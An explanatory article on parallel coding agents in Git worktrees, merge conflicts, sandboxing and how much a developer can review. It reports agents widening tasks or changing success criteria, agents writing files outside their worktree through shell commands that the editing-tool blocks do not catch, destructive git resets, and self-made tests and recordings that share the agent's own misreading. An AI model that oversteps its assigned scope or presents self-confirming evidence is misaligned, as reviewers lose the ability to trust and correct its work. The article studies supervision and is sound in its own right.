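# Parallel coding agents in separate worktrees, and human review of code the agents tested themselves

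## Branches, pull requests and what code review is for

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project's files, edits them, runs commands and returns a finished change. Developers now often run several agents at once, each in its own copy of the project. Many agents test their changes before asking a person to look at them, and some start the program on a desktop in a virtual machine, click through it and record the screen. A person then usually decides whether the change becomes part of the product. This step, called code review, is much older than coding agents. How much an agent's test results and recordings can help with it depends on what reviewers are trying to find out.

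### One change, from request to merge

Most software teams keep their work in Git, a program that records the history of a folder of files. *Version Control and Git*, MIT course notes from January 2026, calls it the de facto standard. The files and their history make up a repository. Each entry in the history, called a commit, is a snapshot of all the files with the author's name, a message about the change and a link to the previous commit.

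Suppose a small online shop promises in its terms that delivery is free from 50 euros, and a customer whose order came to exactly 50 euros complains about paying 4 euros for delivery. The developer who picks up the complaint first creates a branch, so that she can work without changing the version that runs the shop. The Git glossary defines a branch as a line of development. In practice, it is a name that points to the latest commit in a series and moves forward with each new one. The main branch holds the version that everyone builds on, and her commits on her own branch don't affect it.

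She finds the faulty line and corrects it. Before committing, she adds the file to the staging area, Git's list of what will go into the next snapshot. (The list lets a developer commit a bug fix and leave out, say, the debugging lines she added while looking for the bug.) Her change looks like this:

```
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         fee = 0
```

This is a diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. The minus sign marks the old line, which gave free shipping only to orders over 50 euros, and the plus sign marks the new line, which gives it to orders of at least 50 euros. Git stores whole snapshots and works out the diff by comparing two of them. A diff is quick to read because it leaves out nearly everything that stayed the same, but it can also leave out code the reader needs. Here, the reader has to look elsewhere in the program to find out whether `total`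 is the price before or after a discount.

The developer now opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the main one. On the hosting site GitHub, each pull request has its own page. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page shows the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, the diff, and a box listing what still blocks merging. Reviewers can comment on the diff line by line. Often the developer needs a colleague's approval before she can merge. Once she has it, she merges the branch, and the shop's main version has the new line.

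Git merges branches automatically where it can, by finding what each branch has changed since the two diverged and applying all the changes together. It needs help when two branches have changed the same line in different ways. In an exercise from the MIT notes, students create this conflict in a recipe file. One branch changes a cup of sugar to a cup of salt, another changes it to two cups of sugar, and the second merge stops until a person picks a version. However, Git compares only the text, not what the code does. If another branch had switched `total` from euros to cents on a distant line, Git would merge both changes without reporting a conflict, and nearly every order would ship free.

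### What an agent does with the same request, and what a test settles

A developer could also give the complaint to a coding agent. The agent's language model only produces text. MIT's *Agentic Coding* explains that a surrounding program, called the harness, treats certain outputs as requests to use a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. In the course's demonstration, the instructor asks the agent to turn a short script into a proper command-line program that passes a type checker, which checks for mismatched kinds of data. The agent reads the script, edits it, runs the checker, and tries again if the checker finds a mistake.

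In the shop example, an agent would search for the delivery fee, change the line, run some tests, commit to a branch and open a pull request with a description. The description is a work report, the agent's account of what it changed and checked. The full record of the agent's steps, including every command and its output, is called the trajectory. A session can take tens of minutes, which is one reason to start a second agent while the first is busy. The MIT notes suggest giving each agent a worktree, an extra working directory attached to the same repository, so that the agents' edits do not collide.

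An automated test is code that runs other code and raises an error if the result is not the expected one, as MIT's *Code Quality* describes it. Some tests cover a single function and others a whole path through the program, such as logging in and paying. A test for the delivery fix needs two lines:

```
def test_delivery_is_free_at_exactly_50():
    assert delivery_fee(50) == 0
```

The first half of the second line runs the program, and an author can hardly get that wrong without noticing. The `0` at the end is the test oracle, which defines the correct result. It comes from somebody's reading of the shop's terms, and that reading could be wrong. An author who took "from 50 euros" to mean "over 50 euros" would leave the old line unchanged and write a test that expects a fee of 4 euros at exactly 50, and the test would pass.

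Most teams also use continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change outside the author's machine. An author can forget to run the tests, or run them on a laptop where the program works only because of a library she installed last year. CI removes both problems. It can also run the tests that colleagues wrote for other features, and repeat them on several operating systems. But the tests for a pull request's new behavior usually come from the pull request itself. If the author's test expects 4 euros, code that returns 4 euros will pass that test in CI even if the amount is wrong.

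### What review was for

Code review developed from code inspection, which *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes as an intensive process with structured meetings and defined roles. A lighter form, in which colleagues comment on a diff in a shared tool, has since replaced it in both companies and open-source projects.

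Much of what researchers say about the purpose of code review goes back to a 2013 study at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers there, and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. People's main reason for reviewing code was to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than expected. They also helped colleagues share knowledge and kept teams aware of what their members were changing. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) counts ten separate motivations in the Microsoft study. The literature survey in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) also lists shared ownership of the code and a record of why each change was made.

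Several of these can happen in one short review. A colleague who reads the delivery fix may remember that the invoicing program contains the same comparison and needs the same correction. She also learns where the shop computes its fees and, by approving the fix, takes on some responsibility for the result. MIT's *Beyond the Code* makes this point about open-source maintainers, who may turn down working code because they will have to look after it long after its contributor has moved on.

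*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over all four of what it names as the goals of review (finding defects, enforcing standards, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware) at lower cost. It claims that an agent that writes explanations and updates the documentation at every merge spreads knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's passing remarks. That may be right about documentation, but text that nobody has to read does not ensure that anyone knows the system. The four goals also leave out accountability, which seems the hardest to hand over because a company cannot hold a model responsible for an outage. In place of human review, the paper proposes that an *independent* agent check the code, with people stepping in when that agent is unsure or the risk is high, so it still keeps the author and the checker separate.

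### Why review kept up with writing

All these benefits depended on reviewers having time to read. The software engineer Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review*, an essay of 15 June, that they had this time by accident, because writing code was slow and expensive and reading it was fast. A senior developer could read a change more quickly than a junior one could write it, so nobody had to design review to keep pace. The team learned how the system worked as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. Greiler, a code review researcher, similarly argues in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* that review was cost-effective because a meaningful change took longer to write than to understand and evaluate.

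How many authors one reviewer can keep up with depends on the ratio of writing time to review time. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and one hour to review. One full-time reviewer can then keep up with eight authors. If an agent writes the same change in 20 minutes and the review still takes an hour, one agent creates three hours of reviewing for every hour it runs, and five agents create fifteen. Either the review queue grows or the reviewer spends less time on each change.

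Osmani probably makes the past sound a little better than it was. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) recounts research describing review, even before agents, as demanding work that competes for scarce attention. Slow responses and oversized changes were familiar complaints. But the strain on reviewers was limited by how fast developers could think and type.

Besides the point about speed, Osmani argues that review was a check on the author's reasoning. The developer who fixed the delivery fee had read the terms and considered what `total` meant, and a colleague could ask her about it. An agent also reasons, often at length, but the tools usually discard that reasoning once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to work out the intention from the code. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". He regards this as a fixable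 fault in the tools and suggests that agents attach a log of what they tried to do and what they ruled out. Such a log would save the reviewer time, but it would be one more document written by the system under review.

The loss also affects the other purposes of review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, half of the developers who answered the question agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. Greiler writes in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* that when a developer delegates a task to an agent, much of the first review now takes place between the developer and the agent, before any colleague sees the code.

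### From one agent to many

Practice had changed quickly in the months before Osmani's essay.

- **5 October 2025.** The programmer Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, wrote that he had doubted the point of running several agents, since he could barely review the output of one, but had started doing it anyway.
- **24 February 2026.** Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* announced agents that each have their own virtual machine, test their changes in it and attach videos, screenshots and logs; the company Cognition gave its agent Devin a Linux desktop for the same purpose that day, in Cognition's *Introducing Devin 2.2* (2026).
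- **29 May 2026.** Pesok (2026), in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*, described engineers at Cognition running 10 to 20 Devins in parallel, each able to operate the program it had changed and return a test report and an annotated recording.

Review was still a bottleneck for Willison, who reviewed one significant change at a time. He gave his other agents work that needed little review, such as trying out a library, explaining old code or clearing a minor warning. For larger tasks he wrote a detailed specification first, because checking code against a decision he had already made took less effort than working out the purpose of code he had not specified.

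Cursor and Cognition instead tried to make each review less work by having the agent supply evidence. In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins say developers can quickly validate an agent's work using its recordings, screenshots and logs, which they call artifacts. They also say that agents working on their own in the cloud created more than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merged. Both companies sell these agents, and the 30% figure measures how much agent work Cursor accepted, not how much of it was correct.

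Human developers have always tested their own code, and their colleagues gave the results some weight. But a colleague who read the shop's terms herself brought a second understanding of what the program should do. Suppose an agent misreads those terms and keeps the 4-euro fee at exactly 50 euros. It writes a test that expects the fee, the code passes, and the agent attaches a clear recording of a checkout page charging 4 euros. The code, test and recording agree because the same system produced all three from the same misreading, so their agreement doesn't show a reviewer that the fee is correct.

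## How worktrees and virtual machines keep agents apart

An agent's tests run on whatever files are in its folder, so if a second agent is editing the same folder, the tests run on a mixture of two half-finished changes. Hoppe (2026), in *One Trunk, Many Branches*, points out that this mixture will never exist in the finished product, so a reviewer learns little about either change from a pass or a failure. Giving each agent a separate copy of the project prevents this and also stops agents from accidentally destroying each other's work.

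### Two agents in one folder

Suppose two agents work in the online shop's only project folder, one on delivery fees and the other on invoices. Both read `fees.py`. The first agent changes a line and saves the file. A minute later the second agent saves its version of the whole file, based on the old text, and overwrites the first agent's change without an error message.

The folder also has only one current branch, which Git records in a file called HEAD. If the second agent switches to a branch for the invoices, Git replaces the files in the folder with that branch's versions. The first agent's next test then runs on code it has never read, and its next commit goes to the invoice branch. Git blocks a switch that would overwrite uncommitted edits, but an agent can get past the block with `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted edits, including the other agent's. In *Maximize Git Efficiency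 with Parallel Agents and Worktrees*, the programmer Adron Hall (2026) reports losing edits to accidents like these.

The two agents also share a staging area, and `git commit` saves every file in it, whichever agent added it with `git add`. In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, the engineer Mikhalev (2026) measured how often this mixes up two writers' work. He used scripts instead of agents because such accidents can depend on split-second timing and show up reliably only over many tries. Two scripts started at the same instant in a fresh repository. Each made 20 commits per repeat, with one new file per commit in its own folder, and retried if Git reported that the other script had locked the staging area. In some runs, the scripts paused for 200 milliseconds between `git add` and `git commit`.

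| Set-up | Commits attempted | Commits made | Commits with the other script's file | Files lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One folder, no pause, 10 repeats | 400 | 382 | 19 | 0 |
| One folder, 200 ms pause, 10 repeats | 400 | 333 | 333 | 0 |
| One folder, no pause, 50 repeats | 2,000 | 1,876 | 125 | 4 |
| A worktree each, all three settings | 2,800 | 2,800 | 0 | 0 |

With the pause, every commit contained the other script's file. Script A stages a file and waits, and script B stages its own file during the wait. A then commits both files and stages its next one. When B's wait ends, B's file is already in the history, so B's commit contains only A's new file. B then stages its next file, A commits it, and the pattern repeats.

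An agent that sends `git add` and `git commit` as separate commands probably leaves a gap longer than 200 milliseconds, because its model has to generate text between them. An agent that joins them in one command is closer to the runs without a pause, where 5% to 7% of commits were wrong. The reviewer of such a commit sees a file that the pull request doesn't mention and that its author may never have tested.

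These accidents can happen only when two agents work in the same folder. PHP Boy Scout's *They share a disk* (2026) describes a developer who runs up to a dozen agent sessions on one machine, each in a different project. For about a week he ran a monitor that reported any project folder that changed unexpectedly. It reported five, and each time an agent was doing its assigned work in the right place. The only changes he couldn't explain at first were ones he had made himself while tidying up by hand.

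### What `git worktree add` creates

A worktree gives each agent its own folder without a second repository. For the shop, the developer could type:

```
git worktree add -b free-delivery ../shop-delivery
git worktree add -b invoice-totals ../shop-invoices
```

Each command creates a branch at the current commit and a new folder next to the old one, and fills the folder with that commit's files. An ordinary repository keeps its history in a subfolder called `.git`. According to Git's documentation, a new worktree has only a small file of that name, which points back to the original repository:

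```
shop/.git/                           history, branches, settings
shop/.git/worktrees/shop-delivery/   HEAD and index of this worktree
shop-delivery/.git                   a file pointing to the line above
```

Each worktree has its own files, HEAD and index (Git's name for the staging area), so one agent can switch branches or stage a file without affecting another. All worktrees share the branches and the object database, where Git stores every snapshot, so a commit in one folder is immediately visible from the others. Hoppe compares this with cloning the repository several times, which also works but duplicates the history and lets two agents create different branches with the same name.

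Emacs Redux's *Working with Git Worktrees in Magit* (2026) lists stashes among the things worktrees share, so an agent that retrieves the latest stash may get another agent's edits.

A new worktree also lacks everything that Git doesn't track, such as installed libraries and the file with the project's passwords. Without them, the agent may be unable to run the program. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a settings file with commands that install the libraries, copy the passwords and prepare the database each time Cursor creates a worktree.

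### One branch per worktree

Git normally refuses to check out a branch that another worktree is using. Suppose it allowed both agents to work on `free-delivery` in separate folders. When the first agent commits, the branch name moves to the new commit. The second folder's HEAD records only the branch name, so Git now compares that folder's old files with the new commit. The second agent appears to have removed the first agent's change, and its next commit would actually remove it. OpenAI's *Worktrees* gives much the same reason, naming lost commits and inconsistent indexes among the risks.

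A developer can override the rule with `--force`, but it is safer to use a detached HEAD, which points directly to a commit instead of a branch. OpenAI's app for its coding agent Codex starts worktrees this way. Several agents can then begin from the same commit, and the developer creates a branch only for work she wants to keep.

Most current tools run the Git commands themselves, but usually only when the developer asks for a worktree. OpenAI's *Codex app features* lists three modes for a new task: the project folder, a worktree or the cloud. Scheduled Codex tasks get a worktree automatically. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the developer requests a worktree by starting a session with `--worktree`, but sessions she starts from the overview screen move into their own worktrees before they edit anything. Cursor has a command that gives one task to several models, each in its own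 worktree. Hermes Agent creates a worktree for every run started with `-w`, according to Nous Research's *Git Worktrees*, and Firebender's *Worktrees* describes a similar mode.

### Have agents outgrown worktrees?

Irwin (2026) criticizes Git's worktrees in *Escaping the tyranny of worktrees*. He has a commercial interest, since he was writing on the blog of Delta, a product with its own replacement for them. Two of his complaints do follow from Git's design. Only one worktree can use a branch at a time, and merging becomes awkward when the branch a developer needs is in use in another folder.

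He also points out that old worktrees pile up because Git doesn't track when a task is over. The developer at PHP Boy Scout found that two of his sessions spent significant time removing dead ones. Other tools can remove them automatically. Cursor keeps the 25 newest worktrees on a machine by default and may delete older ones, even if the developer made them by hand. Claude Code's automatic clean-up leaves alone handmade worktrees and any with unsaved work.

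Irwin's remaining complaint is that every folder needs its own libraries, settings, build output and servers. Delta has the same problem because it also uses separate folders. Delta gives each workspace its own clone of the repository, which removes the limit on branches, but Irwin still advises teams to write a script that sets up each new copy.

ezyang (2026), a developer with no rival product to promote, also ran into the limits of worktrees. He had several open on one stack, a chain of changes in which each builds on the one before. He was adding features in some and answering review comments in others, and he found Git terrible at bringing the results back into one chain. He recommends Sapling, another version control system. His complaint matters much less for separate tasks on separate branches, which is how most of these tools use worktrees.

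### What the agents still share

Irwin concedes that "Separate checkouts do not create separate computers." Two agents in separate worktrees on one machine still have these things in common:

- Ports, the numbered addresses at which programs on a computer accept connections. Many web projects always use port 3000, so two agents can't both start the shop there.
- Databases. If one agent renames a column or clears the test data, the other agent's tests can fail for no reason in its own code.
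- Credentials. Both agents can usually use the developer's saved passwords and cloud account.
- Caches and installed services. An agent that upgrades the database server upgrades it for everyone.

The port problem can produce false evidence. *Two Writers One Working Tree* (2026) describes how the second agent may silently connect to the first agent's server and "verify" its change against the other branch. It could then give the reviewer a screenshot of a program that works but doesn't contain the change. Hall avoids this with a script that computes a port number from the branch name. Separate database names help in the same way.

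A worktree isn't a security boundary either. An agent in `shop-delivery` normally runs with the developer's own permissions and can write to `../shop` as easily as to its own folder. Claude Code blocks its file-editing tools from changing the main folder, and it blocks Git commands aimed there. According to Anthropic's documentation, these checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so `cp` can still copy a file into the main folder. *Git Worktrees Ate My Edits* describes a developer who kept each agent in a worktree and still found an agent's stray files in his main folder. He lost his own edits when he ran a Git command to clean up the files, and he then moved his agents to separate machines.

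Stronger limits have to come from the operating system or a separate one. On a developer's own computer, Codex runs in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation says that the sandbox typically confines the agent to its current workspace and that network access is off by default. A container goes further and gives the agent its own file system, processes and ports, but it still uses the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine also has its own kernel.

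| | Worktree | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | Files, HEAD, index | Also processes, ports and installed programs | Also the operating system, with a desktop if needed |
| Still in common | The rest of the computer | The kernel, and any folders or passwords the developer passes in | The hardware, and any outside services the agent can reach |
| Cost | Disk space | Disk space and some memory | Memory and disk for a whole system, often rented |
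| Set-up | Install libraries, copy settings | Write a recipe for the container's contents | Prepare a machine and save a snapshot |

OpenAI runs Codex's cloud tasks in containers. Cursor runs its cloud agents in virtual machines (Cursor, *Capabilities*). *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends combining worktrees with separate test data and restricted permissions, and using containers for agents that need their own services. That seems sensible for most teams, but even a virtual machine can't protect a test database on the company network if every agent has the password.

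### A clean merge that breaks the program

Agents often have changes in progress at the same time, and isolation keeps those changes apart only until somebody merges them. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, cite an earlier count of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 79% of which were open at the same time as another agent's. They also replayed 5,936 merges between pull requests that had changed at least one of the same source files, and Git reported a conflict in 21%.

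These conflicts are at least visible, and some are easy to resolve. In Bernstein's *Ten agents one release*, several agents had each added lines at the same place in one file. Each conflict took less than two minutes to resolve because both additions belonged there.

Many developers try to avoid conflicts by giving agents separate parts of the code, as 11 of 14 participants did in *ParallelPilot* (2026). This only partly works, since 79 of the 167 conflicts in a sample by Subramanian and colleagues were between pull requests that changed none of the same files. These conflicts probably occurred because the branches had started from different versions of the main branch, so the merge also compared older changes that only one branch contained.

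A merge can also succeed and leave a broken program. Suppose the shop computes delivery like this:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 4
```

The shop, which is in France, now wants to deliver abroad. Agent A changes the function's signature, the list of inputs it takes, by adding the country:

```
def delivery_fee(total, country):
    if country != "FR":
        return 12
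    return 0 if total >= 50 else 4
```

Agent A finds the one place that calls the function, the checkout page, and updates it along with the tests. All tests pass. Meanwhile agent B, in its own worktree, adds a summary to the shopping basket in a new file. It reads the old function and calls it correctly:

```
def basket_summary(total):
    return f"Delivery: {delivery_fee(total)} euros"

def test_basket_summary():
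    assert basket_summary(60) == "Delivery: 0 euros"
```

B's tests pass too. The developer approves both pull requests and merges them. Git finds no conflict, because A never touched B's new file and B never touched A's function. The first customer to open a basket then gets an error page:

```
TypeError: delivery_fee() missing 1 required positional argument: 'country'
```

Neither agent made a mistake in the code it could see, and both gave the reviewer accurate test results, but those results were for two versions of the program that no longer exist.

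In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) tested this mechanism on 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework. A script renamed each function, added a required input or changed what it returned. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which couldn't see that change, wrote new code that called the function. In 105 of 108 runs, the new code passed alone and merged without conflicts, but failed when combined with the script's change. When the model received a short message describing the other change before it started, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded.

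The 97% failure rate mostly reflects the experiment's design, which forced the model to depend on something the script was about to break. Xia and colleagues also had agents redo 417 pairs of real Django pull requests, and only one of 834 runs failed in this way. That rate is probably too low for everyday work, because the original developers and reviewers had already made those changes compatible. So nobody yet knows how often parallel agents break each other's code before review.

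### Testing the combined code

The basket error is easy to catch by running both agents' tests on the combined code. A merge queue does this automatically. It takes approved pull requests in order and tests each one with the current main branch and everything ahead of it in the queue. It would first test the main branch with A's change and merge that change once the tests passed. It would then test the main branch with both changes. B's test would fail with the error above, and the queue would send B's pull request back before any customer saw the page. Agent B could then add the country in a minute or two.

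Small teams can do the same by hand. The software company OpenReplay advises developers to merge finished branches one at a time. Before merging each branch, they rebase it, which means reapplying its commits on top of the latest main branch. The tests have to run again after the rebase, because a successful rebase shows only that the text of the changes fits together.

Queued changes have to wait to be merged. If the tests take 20 minutes, a queue that handles one change at a time can merge three an hour, and a few busy agents can produce more than that. Many queues therefore test several combinations at once, or test changes in batches and split a batch when it fails. Making the agents themselves take turns would slow the work much more. In a simulation by Subramanian and colleagues, based on 97 repositories, starting each task only after the previous one had finished made the work take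 167% longer in the median case.

A merge queue can only find errors that a test covers. Xia and colleagues give an example in which agent A speeds up a shop by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and changes the existing update function to discard outdated copies. Agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. After the merge, a customer looks up a price and sees 100, B's function lowers it to 80, and the next customer still sees 100, though nothing crashes. To catch this, a test would have to look up a price, change it with B's function and look it up again. Neither agent had a reason to write that test, because B's function wasn't in A's version of the code and the copies weren't in B's.

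## How one developer supervises several agents

Worktrees and merge queues organize the agents' file changes, but a developer still has to choose each agent's task, answer its questions and judge the change it returns, often for several agents. A test report or recording helps her only if she has time to look at it, so the number of agents she runs affects how well she can check each change.

### From choosing tasks to merging

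Suppose the shop's developer has four tasks: a delivery fee for foreign orders, a wrong address on the invoices, a slow product search and a delivery summary in the basket. The first three affect different parts of the code, so she can start an agent on each, in its own worktree. The basket summary depends on the fee function that the first agent is changing, so she leaves it until she has merged that change.

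The developer tells each agent what to build, which files it may change and how she'll decide whether the result is right. Twenty minutes later, one agent stops to ask whether Monaco counts as abroad. She answers, then reads the diff and test results from another agent that has finished, and either merges the change or sends it back with a comment. Then she starts the next task in the free worktree.

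For *ParallelPilot*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 14 colleagues who regularly run several agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time, and they typically started a second agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first. Many chose one main task to watch closely and left the others for later. Ten kept every session visible on screen, but participants still missed things, most often questions and errors, so an agent could sit idle until someone happened to look. One developer returned to a window and couldn't remember what the agent there was supposed to do. Another had let agents' work overlap in one repository, and reconciling the changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

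Agents also sometimes misread the plan, widen the task or change the criteria for success, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which draws on developers' discussions of coding agents. Developers had to watch for this during the work and again at review. The instructions are therefore part of the checking. A developer who wrote down at the start that foreign orders cost 12 euros can catch an agent that tested for 10. Without that note, she has only the agent's test to go by. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work, mostly through improvised habits.

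The side tasks that Willison gave to parallel agents in October 2025 took little effort to check because they produced either small, low-stakes edits or no code he meant to keep. Models have since improved a great deal and can take on much larger tasks, but these usually take longer to check.

Willison also passes on a trick from the programmer Josh Bleecher Snyder, who uses an agent as a scout. The agent attempts a hard task, and the developer discards its code and looks only at which files it changed and where it got stuck. This seems like an easy way to check whether two tasks overlap before starting both.

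### How many changes one person can check

Suppose *n* agents each deliver a change every *T* minutes, and each review takes *r* minutes. In *T* minutes the developer receives *n* changes, which need *n* × *r* minutes of review. She keeps up only while

```
n × r ≤ T
```

If each agent delivers a change every 60 minutes and a review takes 20, one developer can keep up with three agents. A fourth adds one unreviewed change an hour, or eight by the end of an eight-hour day. Even three agents leave her no time to write instructions or answer questions. If those tasks take another 10 minutes per change, she can keep up with only two agents.

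Changes that she sends back cost her more. Suppose the agent needs 15 minutes to correct a change, after which she has to review it again:

| Outcome of the first review | Agent's time per change | Her review time per change | Agents she can keep up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts every change | 60 min | 20 min | 3 |
| She sends every change back once, and the second review takes 20 min | 75 min | 40 min | 1 |
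| She sends every change back once, and the second review takes 10 min | 75 min | 30 min | 2 |
| She sends half the changes back once, and the second review takes 20 min | 67.5 min on average | 30 min on average | 2 |

In the second row, the correction adds a quarter to the agent's time and doubles the developer's. An agent that finds its own mistake saves her a round of review, which is a good reason to have agents test their own work even if the tests prove little. Faster agents don't help her, because a single agent that delivers a change every 20 minutes takes up all her time.

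*ParallelPilot* cites an estimate that people read 20 to 40 lines of code a minute when they concentrate, while agents write 140 to 200. At that reading speed, a developer can cover only 400 to 800 lines in a 20-minute review.

Pesok saw engineers running 10 to 20 Devins at once. By this arithmetic, they could spend 20 minutes on each change only if each agent took 200 to 400 minutes to produce one. If each agent delivered a change every hour, the engineers would have 3 to 6 minutes per change. Pesok doesn't say how long the agents took or how long the engineers spent on each change, but he says automated testing saves the engineers an enormous amount of time because they no longer have to run each change themselves.

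He also reports that events, schedules and other Devins now start more Devin sessions than people do interactively. A bug report can set off an agent, which returns a proposed fix before any developer has read the report. This removes a limit on the number of changes, since nobody has to find time to write each task. Each review probably also takes longer, because the developer first has to work out what the change is for, as Willison found with code he hadn't specified.

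### Fan-out: a measure from robotics

Robotics researchers have long worked on the same problem. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect tolerance (NT) and interaction effort (IE). NT is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. IE is roughly the time the person spends on the robot each time it needs attention.

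```
fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE
```

An agent that works alone for 60 minutes and then needs 20 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 80 / 20, or four. The earlier calculation gave three because it assumed each agent starts its next task while the developer reviews the last one. Here the agent waits for the review, so it delivers a change every 80 minutes instead of every 60, and with *T* = 80 the two formulas agree.

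The robotics research also suggests that both formulas overestimate how many agents one developer can supervise. *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood, divides interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots to choose the next one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do, and telling it. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows. Suppose each extra agent adds only 2 minutes to every 20-minute review. Reviewing two agents' work then takes 44 minutes of each hour, and reviewing three agents' work would take 72, so the limit falls from three agents to two.

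Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by putting a simulated robot in a random place and timing how long it made progress alone. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. People stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get around a small obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people handled.

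The simplest of these robots stop when they hit a tree, so the operator can see which ones need help. But a coding agent that has misread the shop's terms keeps editing and testing, then submits a wrong change as complete, which any status display would show as a success. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem, in which a robot moves quickly toward its target but into a cul-de-sac. Their operators could often see the cul-de-sac on the map, but a developer may not discover the mistake until she reviews the code.

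### What studies of supervisors have measured

As of June 2026, there was little evidence beyond practitioners' accounts. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) describes two burdens, the work of checking what AI produces and the mental strain of sorting through it. The column draws on eight sources that Garousi found in summer 2025, seven blogs or similar posts and one academic paper. He says that his graph of productivity against these burdens is an illustration without data, and that large or long-term studies are still scarce.

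The most direct measurement since then is the experiment in *ParallelPilot*. Sixteen developers at the company, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, had 20 minutes for each of two small apps, with six tasks per app. They used an ordinary coding assistant for both apps, and for one of them they also had the researchers' own tool, which plans which tasks can run together, logs each session and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention.

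| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching sessions (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Feeling of control over the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the last, so the developers could follow more agents with less effort but didn't feel clearly more able to steer them. The experiment left out pull requests, code review and merging, so the developers managed the 3.25 agents without doing the most time-consuming part of the job.

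Larger surveys cover real work but rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited in August and September through social media, referrals and a paid survey site. Most said agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising agents mentally demanding. A developer can have less to do overall and still find the remaining work harder.

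Wu and colleagues also found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The survey doesn't show whether they had good reason to. Some of those commands may have been harmless, but a command can delete data without the deletion appearing in the diff.

For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues at BCG and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 US workers in many occupations about mental fatigue. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", and the people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. The figure for software engineering and development was 18%, according to ITPro's *Concerns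 are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. These numbers don't establish that the agents caused the fatigue. People who oversee many agents may also have more work or longer hours, and Bedard said the team had seen the problem in high performers.

Some of the strain arises even with one assistant. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased people's workload, regardless of code size or experience. Its explanation is that they still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's answers with their own understanding. If that is right, a developer who asks one agent to explain another's change may not save as much effort as she thinks. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of short waits for agents, also gave people only one task at a time. Four participants mentioned running several agents in their own work,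 and one described "skipping between conversations", but the study didn't measure the drawbacks of working this way.

The evidence on working whole days with many agents is mainly anecdotal. O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt* recounts the programmer Steve Yegge's advice to work with agents for no more than 4 or 5 hours a day. He may be right, but none of these studies tested such a limit. They also didn't vary the number of agents and count how many faulty changes the developer approved, which a team would most need to know before setting its own limit.

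### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 one engineer supervised far more agents than any of these studies covered. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Many of its bugs came from memory-management mistakes, such as using memory after the program had released it, and Rust's compiler rejects most such code. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The port took 11 days, and the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model that did the work.

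Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, and other agents worked out when the program should release each piece of memory. He read the results himself and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Two minutes later the agents were interfering with each other. One ran `git stash`, another ran `git stash pop`, and then one ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted edits. A worktree for every agent would have filled the disk, so he put 16 agents in each of four worktrees. He banned every Git command except those that committed specific files. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

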